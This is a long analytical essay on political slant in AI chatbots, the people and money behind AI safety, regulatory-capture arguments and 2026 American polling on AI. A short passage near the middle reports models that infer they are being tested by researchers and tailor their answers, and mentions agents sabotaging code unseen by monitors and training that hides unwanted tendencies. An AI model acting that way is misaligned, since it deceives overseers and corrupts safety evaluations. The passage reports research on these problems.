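In June 2026 The Washington Post sorted models' answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). According to AInauten's article of the same title, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning ones in a single answer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides more than 90 per cent of the time. AInauten adds that the Post used developer access and limited answers to 30 words. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings. The word limit leaves little room for balance, but it can't alone explain GPT-5.5's result, because Gemini usually gave both sides under the same limit.

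Models sold as conservative also leaned left. The Decoder reports that Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's test, but it still gave one-sided left-leaning answers more often than one-sided right-leaning ones. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on Christian and conservative principles, argued for the left twelve times as often as for the right.

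Before Sweden's 2026 parliamentary election, researchers there had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, and compared the texts with the parties' positions. Five models usually ended up near the middle and favoured no party, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Grok departed from the others on migration, crime and gender.

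In October the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the American midterms, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 per cent of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that people using ChatGPT would not see such answers, because Convovo had used developer access.

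The Swedish and American results conflict less than they appear to. A model that leans slightly towards one party in every race will choose that party nearly every time if it isn't allowed to hedge. The 97 per cent figure therefore shows how consistent GPT's lean is in such races, but is little evidence of how strong it is.

Timoneda's study, published in September, found that some systems' answers vary with the user's politics, which an average across users can obscure. In its 7,500 conversations, an invented user first revealed a political identity through small talk and then asked for the system's view. On abortion, GPT agreed with whichever side the user was on, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude took a position 35 per cent of the time with strongly conservative users, without adopting their views, but rarely did so with anyone else. Grok 4.3 agreed with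 conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position regardless of the user's politics.

Timoneda also compared Grok 4.3 with the earlier Grok 3, which had agreed with liberals about abortion as well. Grok's average position barely moved between the two versions, so a single bias score would have missed the change. Other chatbots seem to have changed less. Brookings gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that, apart from Grok, they had not shifted much in response to the new politics in Washington.

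### Before and after preference training

To find out whether preference training causes the slant, researchers have to test a model before and after that training. But a base model, one that has only learned to continue text, often answers survey questions poorly. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of the language model OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222 questions. A model that always answers "no" would reject both a tax rise and a tax cut, so its answers don't reveal a political slant.

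Researchers who have been able to compare models before and after this training have often found a shift to the left, as Santurkar and colleagues did. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier studies as showing that models lean further left after developers train them to follow instructions. Most of those studies used questionnaires.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had the base and alignment-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 complete 84 open-ended sentences. The base model was partisan in both directions, writing that access to abortion should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people". The alignment-trained model called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and listed arguments on both sides, and it described Medicare for All as a policy proposal. Tam suggests that the left-wing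 lean in other studies may come partly from forcing models to choose.

Both findings can be true, because alignment training may teach a model to give both sides when it has room and to choose the progressive option more reliably when it doesn't. Tam studied one small model from 2024, so her result may not hold for the leading chatbots, but it contradicts the idea that preference training always makes a model's writing more partisan.

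In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used AI models to classify large samples of the training text of three openly documented models. In the text for initial training, left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. The ratio was more than six to one in the sample answers that OLMo 3 later learned to imitate, and about four and a half to one in its preference data. Only about 2.5 per cent of this later material took a political side, compared with 5.4 per cent of the earlier text.

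OLMo 3 already leaned the same way on policy before the later training stages, which mostly strengthened its positions, so alignment training seems to have reinforced an existing slant in this model. But OLMo 3 was the only model the researchers could follow through every stage, and its base version gave inconsistent answers.

### Text, raters, rules and facts

Training text is the best-documented cause of models' political lean. Across eight policy issues, Ceron and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.88 between the positions in the text and the positions of the models trained on it. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation can't show that changing the text would change the model. But training on the same web pages would explain why rival companies' models lean the same way. The Decoder suggests that Grok also learned from the same data as other chatbots, or even from their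 answers, which would help explain why Musk found its politics so hard to change.

Raters could add a slant in two ways. They may prefer answers that match their own politics, as OpenAI's 40 or so contractors might have done in 2022. They also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, which teaches a model to tell Democrats and Republicans different things. Results from Timoneda, and from Törnberg and Schimmel, are good evidence of the second effect. The first is harder to check because companies disclose only part of how they train their models. A developer could test it by having Democrats and Republicans rate the same answers, then training one model on each set of ratings.

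Written rules can push a model in any political direction. Since early 2024 Anthropic has rewarded its models for fitting descriptions, such as one in which nobody could tell whether the model was conservative or liberal, and another in which it respects "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". Neither seems meant to produce a progressive chatbot. But under the rules the model should also avoid taking sides where "reasonable people can disagree", and somebody has to decide which questions those are.

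Training models to be accurate may also make them lean left. In 2024 Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained reward models, the programs that rate a chatbot's answers, to score true statements above false ones. The reward models also gave higher scores to left-leaning political statements, and the effect was stronger in larger models, as *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) also notes. The lean on climate change is easy to explain, because one American party more often disputes well-established findings. But the lean was also strong on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, so facts can't account for all of it. The reward models may have learned to reward something else that true and left-leaning statements share, such as a style of writing.

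The finding suggests that critics can't treat every leftward answer as a bias to remove, since removing some of them would make the model less accurate. Training a model for truth doesn't guarantee that it will be free of political slant either, so developers can't assume that it is. People are especially likely to miss the slant in economics, where a prediction about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment may look like a summary of research when it partly repeats an assumption from the training text.

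Search results can add a slant after training. In Convovo's test, Grok's searches brought up a Christian conservative voter guide for 39 per cent of its answers and posts from Musk's network, X, for 41 per cent.

### A pair of questions about the border

All of these tests depend on what counts as a neutral answer, and two of OpenAI's test questions show why that is hard to define. The mildly liberal one is "Why are conservatives opposed to immigrants coming from the southern border?" and the mildly conservative one is "What are the biggest costs of an open US border with Mexico?"

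Suppose a chatbot is asked two questions, one assuming that conservatives object to immigrants and the other that the United States has an open border. If it answers both at the same length and in the same friendly tone, but challenges neither premise, it leaves two doubtful claims standing. Many conservatives say they object to illegal crossings rather than to immigrants, and the United States doesn't have an open border. If the chatbot corrects only the second premise, a grader looking for equal treatment may mark it down. If it corrects both, it has to decide how firmly to correct each, when one generalises about millions of people's motives and the other misdescribes a policy.

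Next it has to list the costs. It could mention lower wages for some American workers, a border town's hospital bills, or migrants who die in the desert. Whether the deaths belong on the list depends partly on whose welfare American policy should serve. The parties disagree about that, so it is a political choice either to include the deaths or to leave them out.

Aiming for the middle of public opinion is still a political choice. A model in the middle of Swedish politics would be well to the left on health care in Texas, and the middle shifts as voters change their views. Ceron and colleagues call real neutrality impossible, because giving every opinion equal room would mean including defences of Nazism. Anthropic concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argues that OpenAI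 talks of objectivity but its test largely examines how ChatGPT behaves towards the user.

For now, company executives make these choices by default, as Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. Some failures would count as bias under almost any definition, such as a chatbot that jokes about Republican senators but refuses to joke about Democratic ones. Developers can find and fix such cases without defining neutrality. For other cases, they can publish the standard they chose so that people who dislike it know what they are disputing.

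### Political slant and loss of control

The measurements support part of the "woke AI" charge. Most leading chatbots lean left in many tests, and in several comparisons the later stages of training strengthened the lean. The measurements don't show that developers intended the lean, and Anthropic and OpenAI ask for balance in the rules they have published.

The differences between products fit Ball and Hackemann's argument that alignment methods serve whoever sets the goal. Gemini gave both sides where GPT-5.5 gave one, and Grok changed between versions.

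Evidence about models' political leanings doesn't show whether research on deception or loss of control is sound. An AI agent that gives politically balanced answers could still sabotage code, and its answers about gun control don't show whether a monitoring program would catch the sabotage.

Some of the research on slant supports the safety field's worries. Tam found that alignment training left the model's internal representation of partisanship intact but mostly disconnected it from what the model wrote. Other methods could restore the connection, and she suspects that training may hide other unwanted tendencies in the same way. Törnberg and Schimmel's models inferred that a researcher was asking and gave the answers they predicted a researcher would want, which in a safety test would make a model look safer than it was.

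## Who belongs to the field, who pays for it and who gains

Nobody has a list of the people who work on AI safety. Critics who call the field a movement usually describe its best-known members and assume that the rest resemble them. Studies of the field's forums, papers and donors allow a better guess, though each covers a slightly different group of people.

### Forums, forecasts and prizes

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examine how it forms and holds together through web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

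Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who wants to do good. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, discovers the AI safety community's forums and takes a job building language models, then spends evenings reading safety papers that other members have posted. They argue that the community's activities reinforce one another. For example, a forecast that AGI is close makes a career in safety look urgent, and the people who choose that career write more papers and forecasts.

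In September 2022, less than two months before FTX went bankrupt, Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could greatly change its estimate of the danger from AI, in either direction. The prize suggests that the community was open to disagreement. But that openness was limited, because the fund chose the question, and people who thought the whole subject was a distraction had little reason to enter.

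The field grew up largely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, researchers worried about extinction avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. To publish, academics usually have to satisfy anonymous reviewers, who may not share their assumptions. A forum post doesn't need that approval, although strangers may criticise it within minutes.

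Ahmed and colleagues give good evidence that a community with shared ideas exists and recruits people. But they chose to study that community, so they can't show how much safety research happens outside it.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller came closer to measuring the whole field, though only through conference papers. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted 2,874 that used only safety terms, 2,959 that used only ethics terms and 609 that used both.

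They then mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out anyone with a single paper. Among pairs of co-authors who each worked in only one of the two fields, 83.1 per cent were from the same field. About half would have been if they had chosen co-authors without regard to field. The two groups mostly write papers separately, which makes it hard to treat everyone who worries about AI as one movement.

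The headline figure exaggerates the separation because it leaves out authors who worked in both fields. They are the largest group, with 2,328 of the 4,564 authors who had two or more papers. Some of them may do little to connect the fields, since a single paper with words from both lists is enough to put someone in this group.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors appear on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people in any such network write with many others, not because of the quarrel between the fields.

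They also counted 9,634 authors whose papers were only about safety, and about 8,400 of those had written just one. A doctoral student who publishes one paper on corrupted inputs and then moves on to medical imaging is a safety researcher by this count, but probably not part of a research community. However, the count excludes forum posts and preprints, where the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe does much of its work.

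### The politics of effective altruists and of researchers

Critics who portray AI safety as left-wing often rely on a survey of a different group, effective altruists. Forlini's figure of 70 per cent left-leaning comes from a 2024 survey of that group, which 2,078 people answered. Only 4.5 per cent said they were on the right, while 7.3 per cent were libertarians and 11.9 per cent were in the centre. Nobody knows how well the respondents represent effective altruism because, like AI safety, it has no membership list.

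The survey of effective altruists is good evidence about the people the White House memo attacked, but much weaker evidence about those who test AI models for a living. Better survey methods would not fix this, because many effective altruists work on malaria or the treatment of chickens, and many safety researchers have no connection with the movement.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports responses from about 125 alignment researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and METR. About 55 per cent called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four called themselves conservative. Men outnumbered women roughly nine to one, and most respondents were under 30. In a companion survey of about 250 effective altruists who did not work on alignment, around 80 per cent were progressive.

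Alignment researchers seem less uniformly left-wing than effective altruists, though conservatives are just as rare among them. But Berg and colleagues recruited respondents by posting on LessWrong, the rationalists' forum, so they mostly reached people who already read it. Corporate engineers who never visit the forum were unlikely to be in the sample, and their politics might differ.

AI researchers in general lean left too. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked researchers and the public to place themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). About 70 per cent of the researchers placed themselves left of the midpoint and 16 per cent right of it, compared with 44 and 37 per cent of the public. The other surveys used different scales, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, a conservative who distrusts safety researchers because of their politics has about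 as much reason to distrust the people who build the models.

Party politics is also a poor guide to what these people want done about AI. About two thirds of the alignment researchers supported pausing or slowing AI development. Yet most rejected the idea that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also make AI more capable. Some advocates of a pause consider doing such work an intolerable compromise.

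The respondents also misjudged one another. They expected their colleagues to think that AGI would arrive within five years, but most didn't. They also expected them to see safety work and capabilities work as incompatible, and again most didn't. If people inside the field overestimate how much its members share one outlook, outsiders can easily do the same.

Leaders of the field also disagree. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with a median of 25. All had accepted invitations to a summit on existential risk, so the group was unlikely to include many sceptics. Their median is far above the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in the large 2023 survey, although the questions differed. The leaders share a worry that most AI researchers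 hold less strongly, but a leader who puts the risk at 5 per cent would probably want very different laws from one who puts it at 95.

### Where the money comes from

The field's funding is more concentrated than its opinions. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

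The growth is recent. A reader commenting on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) calculated that effective altruist grants for long-term risks fell by 13 per cent between 2022 and 2024, after FTX collapsed. Grants for global health fell by 9 per cent. These declines count against the idea of a steadily expanding campaign.

These figures also let us check Robinson's claim, in the eNCA article, that global health has long received more of the movement's money than AI. In 2025 Coefficient Giving approved over $400 million to help people and farm animals, according to its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). GiveWell committed $418 million that year. Some of GiveWell's money comes from Coefficient Giving, so adding the two could count some money twice, but global health probably still received more than AI.

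Robinson's description of the past is accurate but may already be out of date, because the gap had narrowed or closed by 2026. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) predicts that its grants will approach or exceed $1 billion for the year, about what Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit to AI safety. Coefficient Giving had earlier expected GiveWell's recommendations to make up only a little over 10 per cent of its 2026 giving, but it has since promised GiveWell another $1 billion.

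*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) roughly estimates that about half of the money passing through the wider network of effective giving organisations goes to global health and 30 per cent to catastrophic risks, up from 20 per cent. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund is much more specialised, with 86 per cent of the about $34 million it gave in its 2025 round going to work on AI.

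Governments and companies pay for safety research too. Britain started the body that became its AI Safety Institute with £100 million in 2023. The same year, the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy set up a joint programme of university grants for safe machine learning. AI companies employ many safety researchers but don't publish comparable figures for what they spend on them, so nobody can calculate what share of the field effective altruists pay for. Their share is probably very large among independent nonprofits and much smaller among corporate engineers and government testers.

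A dominant donor can also shape a field through hiring. An institute that depends on a foundation worried that AI could cause human extinction may never hire anyone likely to write that the danger is exaggerated. This is a reason to want a wider range of donors, whether or not the foundation is right about AI.

### Spending on the 2026 elections

The balance of money looks different in elections. American charities can't legally support candidates, so most of the grants that pay for safety research can't pay for campaigning. Super PACs have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but nonprofits such as Public First and Build American AI don't have to, even though they can also do some campaigning.

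Leading the Future, the pro-AI network whose backers include Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, had reported raising $75 million by the spring of 2026. That was nearly four times the $20 million that Anthropic gave to Public First, a group on the other side, in a donation announced in February. Neither sum is a final total for the election.

AI companies and their investors thus paid for much of the campaigning on both sides. This fits badly with both the idea that a safety movement is confronting a united industry and the idea that the industry as a whole is using safety to get the rules it wants. Voters who saw advertisements about protecting children or beating China might not have known that rival AI companies had funded them.

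### Baptists and bootleggers

The best-known model of how moral campaigners and businesses come to support the same law comes from the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1983 he described the bans on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups never had to meet, but the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a ban that also benefited the bootleggers.

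Andreessen applies the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are people who sincerely fear the technology, and his bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and freely available models. He adds that some of the Baptists are also bootleggers, because they are paid to worry about AI.

The mechanism is real. If a safety rule costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion loses 0.05 per cent of it, while a start-up with $20 million loses a quarter. The large company might welcome the rule despite the expense. The model helps identify captured rules, which keep competitors out while doing little about the harm. Bans on Sunday alcohol sales fit that description fairly well, because people could still drink on Sundays if they knew a bootlegger, but the model doesn't imply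 that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that in 2023 critics accused prominent signatories of open letters on AI safety of trying to "moat out" their competitors. The accusation was plausible for one signatory, Elon Musk. He signed the call for a six-month pause in the same month that he incorporated his AI company, xAI, which could have used the time to catch up. Most of the other signatories were academics with no company to protect.

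In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic on X of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, described his fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

Amodei answered a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and pointed to the company's support for California's SB 53. That law, passed that September, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Its main duties fall on companies that train the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million, so they cover Anthropic but not a start-up with revenue of $20 million.

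This is a strong reply to the charge as Sacks made it, since a law that exempts start-ups is a poor way to hurt them. It is weaker as a general defence, because a rule can bind the company that proposed it and still help that company if rivals find it more expensive to obey. Anthropic had been publishing safety policies since 2023, so it had to change less to comply with SB 53 than a competitor that had never written one. Anthropic also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would slow down some of its competitors. It may sincerely believe that those limits make the world safer, but they also serve its interests.

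The behaviour of other companies fits Sacks's theory less well. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the stricter California bill of 2024, although the largest companies should gain most from expensive rules. Anthropic first asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. If catastrophic-risk regulation were a reliable way to shut out competition, more of the large companies would presumably have asked for it.

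Regulatory capture can also keep rules weak. Investors in AI companies advise the president, and the September accord lets its signatories arrange much of their own supervision. An economist looking for industry influence would examine both as closely as anything Anthropic has endorsed.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released a statement calling the firm "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also noted that in February Anthropic had dropped its promises to pause on its own if the danger became too great. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists.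 They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. CAIS counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The statement counts against the view that AI safety is a front for Anthropic, because a leading safety organisation, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), attacked the company at a very bad time for it. The statement also counts against the theory that donors dictate what the field says. Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, gave CAIS more than $5 million in 2022. CAIS still criticised Anthropic, and CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, still attacked effective altruists.

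However, the signers may not all want the same thing. A safety researcher might sign because they think Anthropic builds dangerous systems too quickly, and an accelerationist because they think it frightens the public to get regulation. Both can agree that the company doesn't live up to its reputation. Yandle's model also fits here, since Anthropic's competitors stood to gain from the bad publicity whatever the signers' motives. Hendrycks has advised xAI, one of those competitors, though this doesn't show that xAI had any part in the statement.

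Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the field and an early investor in Anthropic, has also supported MIRI, whose leaders want a ban on large training runs. His giving is good evidence that he takes the danger seriously, but not that the people he has funded share a plan, because some of them carry out the training runs that others want to ban.

Anthropic's stock market listing could make the problem of influence worse. Some of its employees have promised to give away much of their wealth, and they are likely to fund AI safety work. Nonprofits that scrutinise the company would then rely on donors whose wealth depends on its share price. A director could see that a damaging report might shrink next year's budget, even if no donor threatened to withdraw a grant.

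## What the public thinks and whether the labels change minds

Much of the money in this dispute goes towards persuading the public. Polls on AI tend to conflate how worried people are, which rules they want, and what they think of the people who campaign for those rules. A voter might believe that AI could wipe out humanity and still want no new law, or want strict laws and dislike effective altruists. Singer argues that the movement reflects public opinion because more than two thirds of Americans are concerned about how fast AI is developing. That figure doesn't show whether those people like effective altruism or have even heard of it.

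### Worry about AI

The best-known figure of the autumn is that 63 per cent of American adults see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. It comes from an online poll of 2,064 adults that the London firm Public First ran for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent called it almost certain that advanced AI could do so, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none. "Terrified" is a strong word for people who chose "moderate", which might mean a 5 per cent chance to one person and 40 per cent to another.

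Polls that word the question differently get different results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73 per cent of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in late May and early June thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. These results are compatible, because someone can be concerned about a risk and call it moderate without thinking it likely.

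Few people vote on this worry. Only 6 per cent of the voters in Jain's poll put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of the whole sample thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Some may have answered without much thought. Others may feel about an AI catastrophe as many people feel about nuclear war, that it would be terrible but their vote won't prevent it.

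In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of respondents said they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves.

### How the parties came to differ

Democrats and Republicans were about equally concerned about AI in 2025. That June, 51 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to the Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*. Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats since 2021. In data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which makes tools for better reasoning, found that people's politics had no statistically significant effect on their overall concern about AI.

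In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used a Gallup panel of workers to compare how likely Democrats and Republicans thought AI was to take their jobs. They detected no difference between the parties until the end of 2025, but by the first quarter of 2026 there was a gap of 4.2 percentage points. They also warn against attributing differences in AI use to politics. At work, 30.1 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans used AI frequently, but the difference was too small to detect once they accounted for education.

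The table compares Pew's result with later polls. YouGov asked in the spring about technology in general. For *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), YouGov asked how serious AI's risks are. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64 per cent said AI is developing too fast.

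| Poll | Date | Answer | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov | About March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end humanity | 46% | 37% |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% |
| YouGov | 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
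| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans seems to grow over time, but the questions also changed. The answer "very serious" indicates strong concern, and Democrats may feel more strongly about AI even where nearly as many Republicans are worried to some degree.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a fairer comparison. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By about mid-September 2026, the figure had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but had hardly changed among conservatives, at 44 per cent. Worry about AI has therefore begun to become associated with being liberal, but only because liberals became more worried.

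Effective altruism probably had little to do with this, since some of the change came before officials started attacking it. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) instead point to Trump's December 2025 order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them. They think the order divided opinion along party lines by putting the president on the industry's side. That explanation fits the timing of the job-loss gap, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the order caused it.

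In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party would handle it better. The Washington Times (2026) reported similar distrust of both parties in an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters that ended in early March.

### Support for regulation

Nearly everyone supports some regulation of AI, but fewer people support stopping its development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91 per cent thought it important for the United States to set guardrails for AI, and 86 per cent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted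 to slow development but not to stop it.

In Politico's poll, which offered a starker choice, 48 per cent agreed that AI was good enough already and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 per cent wanted them to continue because of the benefits. Harris voters favoured a pause by 58 to 28 per cent, and Trump voters by a much narrower 44 to 40 per cent.

A separate online poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), questioned 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, just after Trump's "hoax" posts. Asked which they prioritised most in AI, 73 per cent of Republicans chose safety and 18 per cent chose innovation, compared with 80 and 10 per cent of Democrats. "Safety" is an attractive word, and the pollster didn't say what trade-offs it would involve or whether it meant safety from extinction, scams or chatbots that talk to children. Still, the result shows that Republicans had not come to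 associate the word itself with the other side.

More specific proposals were popular too. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. About 80 per cent of voters nationally wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children, and 62 per cent thought states should be free to regulate AI. Support for penalties was 69 per cent if a company's system went rogue and shut down a power plant, but only 43 per cent if it gave a student the wrong study help.

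The institute had already campaigned against stopping states from regulating AI, so readers might suspect it of choosing questions that favoured its position. Toscano and Stone say they tried to word the survey neutrally, and that some respondents complained it was biased in favour of the industry. Those complaints don't prove that the questions were fair, but other pollsters got similar results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that majorities across the political spectrum think the government has done too little about AI.

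The demand for rules also predates the arguments of September. Sanders and Schneier cite a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 per cent of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. Most of those people had probably never read an essay by Yudkowsky or Amodei, which weakens the claim that a network of effective altruists created the demand.

### Opinion of the people who warn

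Politico asked whether AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it. About half of respondents thought they did, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing meant to make the products look powerful.

Even so, a Quinnipiac poll found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A person can believe that Amodei is sincerely frightened of AI and still conclude that he shouldn't be building it.

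People can also support a company's position without admiring the company. In March, soon after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, YouGov (2026) reported that many Americans thought AI companies should be able to limit how the military uses their tools. Someone could hold that view because they distrust the Pentagon, and have no opinion about Anthropic or its links to effective altruism.

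There are few polls about AI safety advocates as a group, and polls about effective altruism are hard to interpret because few people used to know what it was. People often tell pollsters they have heard of things they haven't. In 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in the movement, surveyed more than 6,000 American adults and checked whether those who claimed to know about effective altruism could describe it. It estimated that about 3 to 7 per cent had heard of the movement, depending on how strict the check was. The share is probably higher now, because the survey took place before FTX collapsed and long before the Defense Department mentioned effective altruism on X.

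The Economist found majority support for effective altruism among people familiar with its ideas, but this is weak evidence of what the public as a whole thinks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 adults know about effective altruism and 30 of them support it. Support among those who know about it is 60 per cent, but the other 950 adults have no opinion yet.

Suppose another 200 of the 1,000 learn about the movement from hostile government posts, and 50 of them like what they find. Support among people who know about it falls from 60 per cent (30 out of 50) to 32 per cent (80 out of 250), although nobody who already knew about it has changed their mind. A newspaper could truthfully report either that the attacks had nearly halved the movement's support, using the percentages, or that they had more than doubled it, using the number of supporters. Forlini asks whether the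 attacks will neutralise effective altruism or give it its biggest platform ever. To answer her, a pollster would have to publish both how many people know about the movement and how many of them approve.

### Before and after September

Forlini wrote on 23 September that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign, and cited Politico's 63 per cent figure. A single poll can't show growth, and the dates of this one don't support the claim either. Public First started interviewing on 13 September, the day before Trump's posts, and finished the day after them.

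The missing baseline is hard to supply from another poll, because the questions and the people surveyed differed. In early June, 27 per cent of registered voters thought extinction likely. In September, 37 per cent of all adults, asked to grade the risk, called the destruction of humanity almost certain or a significant risk. The ten-point difference may therefore have nothing to do with a change of mind. Comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare, according to Our World in Data.

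Quinnipiac repeated a question in its September poll, and 53 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 March. Neither the summer's break-ins nor the attacks on people who warned about them seem to have changed that opinion much. But the question is about daily life, so people who use a chatbot for recipes could come to fear extinction without changing their answer.

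Even two identical polls, one from August and one from October, couldn't isolate the effect of the attacks, because other events in between could also have changed opinion. In September, Coxon resigned, Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, Trump called the danger a hoax, and six companies signed an accord with Trump. Concern was also rising before then. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) report from a June Pew survey that Americans had become more worried over the years and that young adults' concern was still climbing.

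Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the news alone would have raised the share of worried Americans from 40 to 55 per cent, but the attacks persuaded some people to ignore it, so the share reached only 50. The attacks would have prevented a third of the increase. But the polls would show only a rise of ten points, and a commentator would say the attacks had failed or even backfired.

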